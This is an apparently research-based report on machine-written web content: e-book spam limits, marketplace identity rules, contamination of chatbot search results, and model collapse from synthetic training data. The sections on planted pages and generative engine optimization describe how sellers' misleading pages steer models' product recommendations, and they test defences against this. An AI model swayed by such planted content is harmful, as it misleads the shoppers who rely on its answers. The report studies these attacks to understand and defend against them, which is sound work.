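Amazon first lowered its limit on new titles in September 2023, to three a day per publisher. It said then that it had not seen a spike in publishing, according to Publishers Weekly. Publishers could still upload over 1,000 books a year each, and monthly releases roughly doubled over the next two years. Amazon later set a limit of ten titles a week, and on 21 September 2026 it cut this to two per format, according to Holloway (2026) in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*. Publishers who expect to create many titles can ask Amazon for an exception.

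The new limit of two a week still allows 104 novels a year. Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 under 21 pen names in one year, would now need an exception or a second account. But most of the extra books come from a broad group of authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that 287 of the 385 authors who kept releasing books with substantial AI text published more than before, and even the most prolific released only dozens a year. The limit will probably stop the largest mass producers but have little effect on the total number of books.

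The e-book seller Rakuten Kobo is stricter and rejects 45% of the titles people try to upload, according to Holloway. That figure does not show how many of the rejected books were machine-written or how many honest authors Kobo turned away.

Labels have had less chance to work because Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but, as Reimers and Waldfogel note, does not show buyers the declarations. None of the 14,419 novels carried a disclosure of AI use for readers. If Amazon did show the labels, they would probably hurt honest authors. Dibia cites 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. Spammers can avoid that penalty by lying, so enforcing the rule requires a detector. A detector has far more text to work with in a book than in a review.

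Removal on complaint works best for people with influence. Swisher got the imitation biographies taken down by writing to Amazon's chief executive, but Michigan Public's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024) points out that most authors cannot do that. Removal also may not last. Copies of the technology journalist Joanna Stern's book quickly disappeared from Apple Books after she contacted Apple in May 2026, but at least three others were on sale a month later, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Books and Amazon Are Lousy With AI-Generated Books* (2026).

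Faster removal would also mean more mistakes. Umstattd (2026), in *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors*, describes authors who lost their accounts, all their books and the royalties they were owed, with little or no explanation. These anecdotes do not show how often this happens.

### Identity checks, brand registries and payment holds

Since June 2023 the INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces in the United States to verify the bank account, tax number and contact details of high-volume sellers, meaning those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. A fraudster with ten accounts and 190 sales on each would stay below the threshold. The law also covers only physical goods, not e-books. The European Union's Digital Services Act has no minimum number of sales. It requires marketplaces, except small ones, to collect traders' identity details before letting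 them sell and to make their best efforts to check those details.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned seller to return under a new name, and they give a cheated customer someone to pursue. They do not establish whether a product matches its listing. They also miss most ghost stores, which sell through their own websites rather than a marketplace. The companies that host a ghost store, sell it advertising and process its payments are best placed to check it. To judge whether identity rules work, regulators would need to compare complaints per order before and after the rules took effect. A count of blocked accounts would have the same weakness as the platforms' counts of removed reviews.

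Brand registries, such as Amazon's, let trademark owners control the listings for their products and report copies. This helps an established kettle maker but does little for Lelyveld's family or most authors, because few people have trademarked their names and the United States does not normally register the title of a single book as a trademark. A seller of shoddy goods can also join by registering a made-up brand name.

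A payment hold delays the seller's payout until customers have had time to complain. Suppose a ghost store sells 500 dresses at $80 each in a two-week closing-down sale. If its payment company pays out after two days, the operator can disappear with most of the $40,000 before the first parcel arrives from overseas. If the company holds the money for 45 days, it can use that money for refunds. An honest new shop would face the same delay, and might have to borrow to buy more stock.

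## What happens when AI answers draw on machine-written pages

A shopper who asks a chatbot for a quiet kettle may never see a list of search results, because the chatbot reads them and writes a single answer. The fourth premise of the contamination argument is that machine-written spam reaches AI systems, and chatbot searches like this are one of the two ways it gets there.

### How a chatbot answers from the web

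In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from documents that a search has just fetched for it. The process usually has five steps:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A retriever, a program that scores pages against a query, picks out some candidates from the index.
3. A re-ranker, which is slower but more accurate, puts the candidates in order.
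4. The system copies passages from the top pages into the model's prompt, next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer and cites the pages it used.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) measures the share of machine-written pages at three points. *Pool contamination* is their share of all the pages the search could return, *exposure contamination* is their share of the top results, and *citation contamination* is their share of the pages the answer cites. Suppose machine-written pages make up 300 of 1,000 pages about quiet kettles, four of the top ten results and one of the five pages the answer cites. The three shares are then 30%, 40% and 20%. In this example, the ranking favours machine-written pages, but the model cites only one of the four in the top results.

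### What happens as machine-written pages are added

Yu and colleagues at the South Korean search company Naver took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries, and downloaded ten pages from Google's top results for each. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, write 20 new pages per question in the style of a content farm, each blending several of the originals and using distinctive keywords from them. They added one new page per question in each of 20 rounds and tested two rankers: BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by keywords, and GPT-5-nano itself.

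| Pages added | Share of pool | Share of top ten (BM25 / language model) | Share of citations (BM25 / language model) | Correct answers (BM25 / language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% / 76% | 77% / 79% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% / 80% | 87% / 82% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

After 20 rounds, BM25's top ten results contained about eight of the 20 synthetic pages and two of the ten originals, so a synthetic page was about twice as likely to appear as an original. But the answers stayed about as accurate as before.

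One reason is that the team made each synthetic page by summarizing pages that Google already ranked highly. A larger model judged 66.8% of the synthetic pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. The experiment therefore shows what happens when competent summaries fill search results, and most real spam would be a harder test. Yu and colleagues worry more about the loss of diversity. Eight pages that blend the same ten originals look like eight sources but contain no independent evidence, so an error in one original could appear to have wide support.

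A second test added misleading pages. GPT-5-nano drafted them without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. These pages made up 24% of BM25's top results when they were half the pool, and 19% when they were two-thirds of it. The language-model ranker included almost none of them in its top results, and the answering model hardly ever cited them, whichever ranker was used.

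Both figures are far below the misleading pages' share of the pool, so BM25 ranked those pages lower than the originals. One likely reason is that they lacked the originals' keywords. Yu and colleagues still call BM25's result a critical vulnerability. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, but some of that drop may be noise, because accuracy also moved between 66.6% and 69.0% with the language-model ranker, which passed almost no misleading pages to the answering model.

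### When a chatbot reads its own answers

People also publish chatbots' answers as articles, which the same chatbots may later find. Druck and Smith simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse* (2026), using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They started from pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. In each round, the model answered the question ten times from its current sources, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which became sources for the next round.

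The three designs differ in how the articles enter:

- *Replace All* swaps every source for a self-written article in each round.
- *Replace One* swaps a single original source per round.
- *Search* adds one article per round to a pool that keeps the originals, and a search picks the ten best-matching passages. This is the most realistic design.

Most of the questions were about the best products, places or people. Druck and Smith counted the answers to these as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same ones. For open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, they required every pair of answers they sampled to be paraphrases of each other. By these criteria, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (80%) collapsed. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the rate for "best" questions was 88% in both replacement designs and 77% in the Search design. In control runs, which added no self-written articles, the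 answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling.

A single self-written source was often enough to cause collapse. In the Replace One design, 3% of the "best" questions had collapsed before any self-written articles were added, and 23% had collapsed after the first. Replacing every source at once raised the share only to 29%. For open questions, a single article raised the share from 21% to 51%.

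One example question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" At first, the streamer Squeezie appeared in two of ten answers. An article based on one of those ten answers, picked at random, had an 80% chance of leaving Squeezie out, and answers that relied on the article would probably leave Squeezie out too. After five rounds, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. Ninja, who had appeared in many of the first answers, was in none. When Druck and Smith ran the simulation nine times, different streamers survived each time, so the final list depended partly on luck. If the same thing happened with kettles, a good but little-known model could disappear from the answers without anyone having judged it worse.

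Machine authorship alone does not explain the collapse. In the second round of the Replace One design, the model cited 38.9% of its own articles, compared with 9.4% of the original sources that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% of the human-written ones. The model's own articles answered the question more directly, but even among sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, it cited 38% of its own articles and 13% of the originals. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own writing, but cannot tell whether the cause is style or content, since an article that repeats the model's earlier answer will agree with what the model is about to write. Testing articles by a different model, or articles that gave a different answer, would help to separate the two explanations.

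The simulations also leave out fresh human writing. On the real web, people keep publishing new kettle reviews, and a chatbot's own article has to rank well before the chatbot can find it. Druck and Smith say they have not proved that the collapse is already happening. They work at Graphite, which studies how companies can appear in AI answers, so their employer benefits from interest in the subject. Unlike in model collapse, the model in their loop never changes, so removing the pages it wrote should bring the variety back.

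### How many of ChatGPT's sources are machine-written

Druck and Smith estimate that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in answering their questions in June 2026 were AI-written. A year earlier, Graphite had put the share at 18% for both ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Growth explains less than half of this difference of about 25 percentage points. Measured by the 2026 method, the share rose from 38.9% to 42.7% between January and June, and a full year at that pace would add about nine points.

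Much of the remaining difference between the two studies probably comes from the choice of questions. More than four-fifths of the 2026 questions asked for the best of something, and these drew a higher share of AI-written sources (45.8%) than open questions did (27.5%). In January the figure for open questions was 20.6%, close to the 18% from 2025. The studies also defined AI-written pages differently. The 2026 study counted any page that the detector GPTZero labelled "AI" or "Mixed", while the 2025 study used another detector, required more than half of the text to be AI-written, and covered only articles and lists.

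The higher figure may be closer to what shoppers encounter, since they often ask for the best of something. But it includes pages that were partly written by people, and neither study measured how many of the pages were spam.

### Whether rankers prefer machine-written text

Early evidence suggested that search software favours machine-written text. Many modern retrievers are neural. They turn the query and each page into lists of numbers and compare the lists, which lets them match pages by meaning as well as by shared words. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had a language model rewrite human-written passages without changing their meaning, and put both versions in one collection. On scientific abstracts, BM25, which ranks by shared words, put a relevant human-written original first for 26.7% of queries and a machine rewrite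 first for 21.0%. After a neural re-ranker reordered the results, the figures were 19.7% and 39.7%. Human judges, who didn't know which version was which, found the two about equally relevant.

Later work confirmed the preference in the models that Dai and colleagues had tested, but traced it to the models' training. All of those neural retrievers had learned from MS MARCO, the collection that Naver's researchers used, in which people mark the passages that answer each query. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared retrievers before and after this training. One retriever, Contriever, at first favoured human-written abstracts for 27.7% of queries and machine-written versions for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, it favoured the machine-written versions for 31.0% and the human-written ones for 24.0%. Training on a different set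 of human-written text made all four retrievers in the study favour human writing on that set. Training on machine-written text mostly had the opposite effect, so retrievers trained on new web pages could develop a stronger preference for machine-written text.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels preferred machine-written text in nearly every comparison, while the other eight had mixed preferences. They attribute this preference to the training data, in which passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and specific than the rest, so a retriever learns to favor those qualities wherever they appear, including in machine-written text. They reduced the preference by balancing the training examples or by removing part of the retriever's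 numerical representation of a page.

The role of fluency is disputed. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argued that retrievers overrate text that a language model finds easy to predict. When Xion and Nejdl checked this with the retrievers' own measure of predictability, the more predictable version of a text scored higher only about half the time. Huang and colleagues did find a link across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, but the correlations were at most 0.033 in magnitude, so predictability alone explains very little of a passage's score.

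Keyword rankers show no consistent preference for human-written or machine-written text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). BM25 favoured the synthetic pages in the Naver experiment probably because the researchers had told the generator to use the right keywords.

By contrast, *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that telling three models who had written each source could make them favour sources labelled as human in their citations. Few web pages carry such a label, and a spammer could easily fake one.

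### Why machine-written pages still rank poorly on Google

Machine-written text made up only 14% of the ranking articles in Graphite's study of Google, even though laboratory tests suggest that rankers tend to prefer it. The results are compatible because the laboratory tests compare two versions of the same passage, with no links, site reputation or user behaviour to separate them. On the web, a machine-written page is rarely equivalent to a good human-written one, and it often lacks the age, links and site reputation that help a page rank. A slight advantage in how well the text matches the query cannot make up for these differences.

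Naver's experiment also gave the synthetic pages unusually favourable conditions. Its researchers built them from Google's top results and added two for every original. Even if two-thirds of the web were synthetic, the synthetic share of a live search engine's top results would not necessarily reach 80%.

The preference matters more where a system has little information besides the text. For instance, a company's internal document search has no web links to use, and neither does a shop's chatbot that searches customer reviews. On the open web, rare queries come closest to this situation.

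### Tests of planted pages

The BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how easily one page can change an AI answer to a rare query. Germain published a page on a personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain at the top. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain reports that both then repeated the claim to anyone who asked. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this subject, which made it easy to dominate. The test is weaker evidence about common products such as kettles, where a planted page would compete with thousands of others.

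Companies now sell this kind of influence as generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will cite them. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but Google's spam policy forbids attempts to manipulate AI answers. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026, a consumer-rights programme on Chinese national television showed a GEO service taking only days to get major assistants to recommend a product that did not exist.

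Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, measured how a planted page changes a model's product recommendations once the model has read it. They assembled 600 shopping requests for products such as office chairs and baby monitors, each with a shortlist of products and a set of web sources. For each test, they picked a product that suited the shopper less well than the best option, or failed one of the shopper's requirements, and replaced one source about it with a misleading page from the seller. Google's Gemma 4 31B put the flawed product in its top three 3.4% of the time when the replacement was a truthful page of the same length and format, and 79.6% of the time on average when it was misleading. Two other small models were just as easy to mislead, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 4.6% to 72.6%.

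These rates are upper estimates of the danger, because the researchers gave the planted page directly to the model, while a real seller would first have to get it into the search results. The study also did not test the strongest commercial models. Still, the result is far worse than in the Naver experiment, where the answering model hardly ever cited misleading pages. One reason may be that a model can check a general fact against its training, but its training provides little information about whether a particular chair fits a tall person.

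Tang and colleagues looked for real-world manipulation by paying a GEO company to publish two articles about an invented firm. They used the accounts that posted the articles, and the client names in those accounts' other articles, to uncover a network on three Chinese platforms. They analysed 1,985 accounts with about 466,000 posts that looked like paid promotion. On one platform, the median account had nine followers, so its articles can only have reached many people through search engines and chatbots. The study did not determine whether a machine wrote the articles.

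They then asked nine American and Chinese assistants the shopping questions that the articles targeted. The network's own accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting every page that named one of the network's clients raises this to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine news and reviews. In a larger set of questions about 14 clients, the answers named the client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68%.

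Tang and colleagues conclude that the placements work, but the 52% figure does not prove it. Some clients were already well known, and clients with more articles were not named more often. The rate also varied by category, from at least 79% in five categories to at most 17% in four. Answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page did and 15% of the time when none did, but either the articles or the client's real popularity could explain that difference. Researchers could test the effect convincingly by choosing at random which of several similar products to promote, then comparing how often assistants recommended the products before and after.

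Results can also depend on how researchers access an assistant. The team queried ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs, the interfaces meant for programmers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that the websites shown through these APIs overlapped with those in the consumer versions by only 12% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. The two consumer versions shared 5.4% of their displayed websites with each other, so a page that influences one assistant may never reach the other.

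### Defences against planted pages

The simplest defence is to change the model's instructions. Wen and colleagues tried five versions, and the best made the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before it ranked the products. On one model, this cut the rate at which flawed products reached the top three from 78% to 39%. On the weakest model, the rate fell only from 91% to 73%. With truthful pages, the rates were just 8% and 13%. Asking for reasons and citations made flawed products more likely to be recommended on two of the three models. A model can easily cite a misleading page as its reason. Telling the model to ignore commands hidden in web pages made little difference, since most of the misleading pages contained false or selective claims rather than commands.

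Other defences screen each source before the model uses it. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), the model sorts sources into those it can rely on, those it may use only as a fallback and those it must not cite. *GEO-Flag* (2026) trains software to recognize pages optimized for AI search. But honest businesses may optimize their pages too, so such a flag is weak evidence of deception.

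Filtering out AI-written sources would be even less precise. It would remove more than two-fifths of the sources in the June 2026 sample, including honest pages. Druck and Smith point out that it would also miss an article whose human author copied a chatbot's list of recommendations.

Tang and colleagues argue that judging articles one at a time cannot stop a coordinated campaign, because each article looks ordinary. The wording is also easy to change. After the television programme used ranked lists as its example, the share of the network's posts with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% the following September, while other formats grew. The coordination is easier to see, because accounts posted about the same clients in the same weeks far more often than chance would predict. Among pairs of accounts that regularly copied each other across platforms, the median copy appeared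 within 32 minutes. As with fake reviews, the platforms that host the accounts are in the best position to act, since an AI company usually sees only the finished page.

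## What training on machine-written text does to AI models

Machine-written pages also reach AI systems through their training data. An operator can block a bad page that misleads a chatbot during a search, but a model that has learned from millions of such pages keeps what it learned until someone retrains or replaces it. The fifth premise of the contamination argument is that training on these pages makes AI systems worse or more uniform. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on model collapse.

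### How models lose rare cases

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose information about rare cases, and later converge on output that barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

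The main cause is that every sample is finite. Druck and Smith give the example of rolling a die ten times without getting a 2. If someone then reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never land on 2 again. Any given number has about a 16% chance of not appearing in ten rolls, so on average about one of the six disappears in the first round. Similarly, a subject found in one document in a million is missing from about 37% of samples of a million documents.

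Models also add errors of their own. A model may be too simple for its data, or its training method may miss the best fit. More data does not fix these errors, and the next model learns them when it trains on the first model's output.

The simplest case to work out is a bell curve. Suppose kettle prices follow a normal distribution with a mean of $40 and a standard deviation of $10. A "model" sees n prices and fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those prices most probable. It then generates n new prices for the next model to fit, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the prices from their own mean. Prices in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds:

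expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, and the standard deviation is about $6. Rare cases decline much more. If the mean stays at $40, the share of kettles costing over $60 falls from one in 44 to about one in 2,100.

The 37% is an average, pulled up by a few runs in which the variance happens to grow. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages, because developers cannot afford to train a large language model many times. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero even when a formula corrects the bias in each fit.

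The variance shrinks more slowly when n is larger. With a million prices per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance. A training corpus has billions of documents, but an obscure subject may appear in only a dozen of them, so a model could lose its knowledge of that subject long before it got noticeably worse overall.

### The experiment that made model collapse famous

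Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Then they gave it each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from those articles and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on for nine generations.

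Each model was tested on real Wikipedia text for perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations of models trained only on machine-written text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

The ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

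The experiment's design made collapse more likely than it would be on the web. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual ones. Each generation learned from the output of a single small predecessor. The variant that kept 10% of the original text is closer to real conditions and did far better. Its models also trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

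### Replacing old text or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, the error on test stories from the original collection rose from one generation to the next. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment is evidence for keeping the original data whether people or machines wrote it.

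The team also proved the difference for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If E is the first model's error and n is a model's place in the sequence, then:

error when new data replaces old = E × n

error when new data joins old = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many terms it has. The tenth batch of data brings new random errors, but it is only a tenth of the tenth model's training data, so it shifts that model only a tenth as far. Because the formula counts squared error, the batch adds a hundredth of E. When each new batch replaces the old data, it is the whole training set, so its errors have their full effect and add to the inherited ones. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of statistical models.

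The table gives the approximate error at three points in the sequence, with the first model's error set to 1. In the third column, the training set grows but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The last column shows what the error would be with the same amount of real data.

| Model | New data replaces old | Growing, but all synthetic | New data joins old | All real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
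| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

A larger training set slows the growth in error, but only keeping the old data stops it, even though the original data is just 1% of what the hundredth model trains on. In this setting, training on the added synthetic data is still wasted effort, because the hundredth model has 100 times as much data as the first and does worse. If all that data were real, its error would be 99% lower than the first model's.

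Keeping old data did not fully protect image models. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces continued to differ in major features, such as gender, but lost details such as glasses.

### Why a small share can stop further progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They found that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. For a simple linear model with plenty of data, the error is roughly:

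error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of quantities the model has to learn, and σ² is the random noise in the data. The synthetic share is p, and c² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the truth. More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below p²c².

With σ² and c² both equal to 1, a synthetic share of 1% sets this floor at 0.0001. The floor makes up half of the error only once the model has 10,000 examples for each quantity it has to learn. With a share of 24%, the floor is 0.058 and makes up half of the error at 17 examples for each quantity. "Collapse" here means that extra data stops helping, so a model trained on 1% synthetic data could still be excellent.

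Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the models' improvement, and the team expected progress to stop eventually.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. In the Gerstgrasser model, the error also levels off instead of falling when new data is added to old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this avoids collapse because the error has a limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues call it collapse because more data no longer helps. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some researchers mean any increase in error, others an increase without limit, and others the loss of variety or of rare cases. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, and two teams disagreed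 about whether the same graph showed collapse.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each batch of synthetic data has new random errors, which partly cancel out, while Dohmatob and colleagues assume a consistent bias, which doesn't. Machine-written web text has some consistent biases, such as a cheerful tone and frequent use of "notably", so Dohmatob and colleagues' formula may describe style better. It is less clear whether chatbots' factual mistakes are equally consistent.

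Dohmatob and colleagues also use "synthetic" for any data that differs systematically from the real data used to test the model. A freelancer's careless health article could therefore count as synthetic, while a carefully checked chatbot draft might have little effect.

### Which assumptions fit the web

In the most alarming experiments, new text replaces old text on a larger scale than it does in practice. Common Crawl's old archives still exist, and the developers of Olmo 3 used 104 of them. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading AI companies already hold large collections of human text from before machine-written pages became widespread.

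Text written before ChatGPT existed helps less with new subjects. A model can learn about a kettle launched in 2026 only from recent pages, and about half of new articles are machine-written. If most of these rephrase the manufacturer's description, the model will learn little about how the kettle performs in use. The same applies to new laws, medicines and public figures.

Many different models now write for the web, which probably helps limit the narrowing of knowledge. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that diversity among models reduces this narrowing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its mathematical setting, a model collapses if an unstable source feeds into it, directly or through other models, but can train entirely on synthetic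 data without collapsing if all its sources are stable. However, competing companies train on overlapping web crawls, so their models may share many gaps and mistakes.

People also choose what to publish. *Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people or institutions select which machine-written text persists and becomes training data. Someone who asks a chatbot for five versions of a paragraph and posts the best one adds a judgment the model did not have. However, *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites earlier work showing that if a scoring program picks the training examples, repeated retraining gradually optimizes the model for whatever the program rewards. Spammers keep the pages that attract clicks and sales, which are poor measures of accuracy. The Amazon sellers who published error messages as product titles had not read the text.

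Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in overall error is unlikely. They calculate that in one simple model of the process, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. They expect models to lose some rare data much earlier than that, but cannot say how much or how quickly. Two of the four, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the study that recommended keeping old data, so this paper is not an independent assessment of that study.

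### Experiments with real web pages

Most collapse experiments use small, tidy datasets. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how models perform when trained on real web text. They applied five filters used in published training corpora to a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. RefinedWeb, a standard filter, kept 13% of the text, while the stricter DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

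The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) eventually did best on the unfiltered text. Many even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can keep junk separate from good text and still learn from the junk, for example that "France" and "Paris" often appear together.

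This is reassuring about text that is recognizably junk, but a fluent falsehood can be worded just like a true statement. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model will learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. In their check of web pages on four exam subjects, pages that supported the correct answers outnumbered those that contradicted them by more than ten to one. But all of the pages date from before 2023, and the team leaves open whether AI-generated content will be harmful.

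Filtering also still makes sense at today's scale. They estimate that training on their full collection of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on data selected with RefinedWeb's filters only if the run used about 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs.

Experiments on low-quality text, such as those by Xing and colleagues (2025) with social media posts, cannot show whether machine authorship itself harms models, because people write bad posts too. A better test would compare models trained on human-written pages with models trained on machine-written pages of similar quality on the same subjects.

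It is also unclear how much machine-written text current training corpora contain. The 24% estimate by Visokay and colleagues describes Common Crawl before developers filter it, and filtering could raise or lower that share. Suppose a filter keeps 2% of human-written pages. If it keeps only 1% of machine-written pages, their share falls from 24% to about 14%. If it keeps 4% of machine-written pages because they are fluent and well organized, their share rises to about 39%.

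The higher figure is plausible because language models help define quality. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes how the developers of FineWeb-Edu, a popular corpus of educational text, had a language model score half a million snippets. They then trained a smaller program to apply similar scores to hundreds of millions more. If the language model gives higher scores to writing like its own, the filter will too. However, machine-written text is most common on poorly connected sites, and many of those pages may be too thin or repetitive to pass the filter.

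### How developers filter their training text

After developers remove duplicates, quality filters take out much of the obvious rubbish. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of machine-made nonsense. The filters behind FineWeb, a general web corpus, kept 3% of the archived maze pages. A search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents turned up one such page, which FineWeb's language filter had rated as English with 98.5% confidence. These pages are an easy case because a simple program assembles their sentences without regard to meaning. Language models' mistakes are harder to filter out because they usually appear in text that makes sense.

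A developer could instead run an AI-text detector on every page. The best detectors are accurate but expensive. Desai and colleagues reported a cost of $27 per thousand documents for one recent chatbot. At that rate, checking the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's duplicates were removed would cost about $262 million. Open Pangram would be much cheaper, but deleting every page it flagged would remove more than a quarter of the honest pages that mix English with another language, along with some of the rare knowledge the filter was supposed to protect.

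A cheaper alternative is to train only on text collected before ChatGPT's release, which avoids nearly all chatbot spam but not older machine translation. The model then has no information about later events unless it searches the web. A compromise is to use old archives for most subjects and add recent pages only from trusted sites.

Developers can also use sources with a known history. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or has an open licence. Companies can also pay publishers for their archives. A licence doesn't show whether a person wrote the text, but a newspaper's articles from 2010 are more likely to be human writing than its articles from last month. Such sources may become more important as more websites block AI crawlers. If careful publishers block crawlers more often than spammers do,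 the average quality of the pages that crawlers can collect for free will fall, even if the quality of the web as a whole stays the same.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

Many AI developers deliberately train models on machine-written text. Dolezal and colleagues expect web pollution to have little effect on the later stages of training, where developers mostly use newly generated data or data from interactive environments. This is consistent with the research on collapse, because developers can check their synthetic data and control how much of it they use.

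Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems. If a program checks the answers and keeps only the correct solutions, the next model trains on data that is more accurate than the model that wrote it. Even a checker that lets through 5% of the wrong solutions produces a set that is about 97% correct. The checker adds information the model lacked, just as fresh human data would. A program can check computer code by running tests on it, but checking a review of a kettle automatically is much harder.

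Training data can lose variety even when every solution is checked. If the model solves 90% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones, 1,000 attempts at each kind produce 900 correct solutions to easy problems and 50 to hard ones. The share of hard problems falls from half of the attempts to about 5% of the solutions that pass the check. Developers can offset this by generating more attempts at the hard problems.

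Spam offers no such control, because nobody has checked it for accuracy or labelled it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that, in its statistical model, training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse, and that developers who mix in real data must choose the amount of synthetic data carefully. They cannot do that if they don't know which documents are synthetic. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse offer no test for an unlabelled corpus.

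### Whether better models refute the fear

Language models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, even as the machine-written share of web pages rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. The training data for at least one model, JoyAI-LLM Flash, included text crawled as late as October 2025. In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, the damage appeared within a few generations, but AI companies have since released several generations of models without similar damage. This is strong evidence against rapid collapse under the methods developers actually use.

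It is weaker evidence that machine-written text does no harm, because developers also used more computing power, better filters and more checked synthetic data over the same period, and these improvements could have hidden any harm. Nobody knows how good the same models would have been with an equal amount of new human text.

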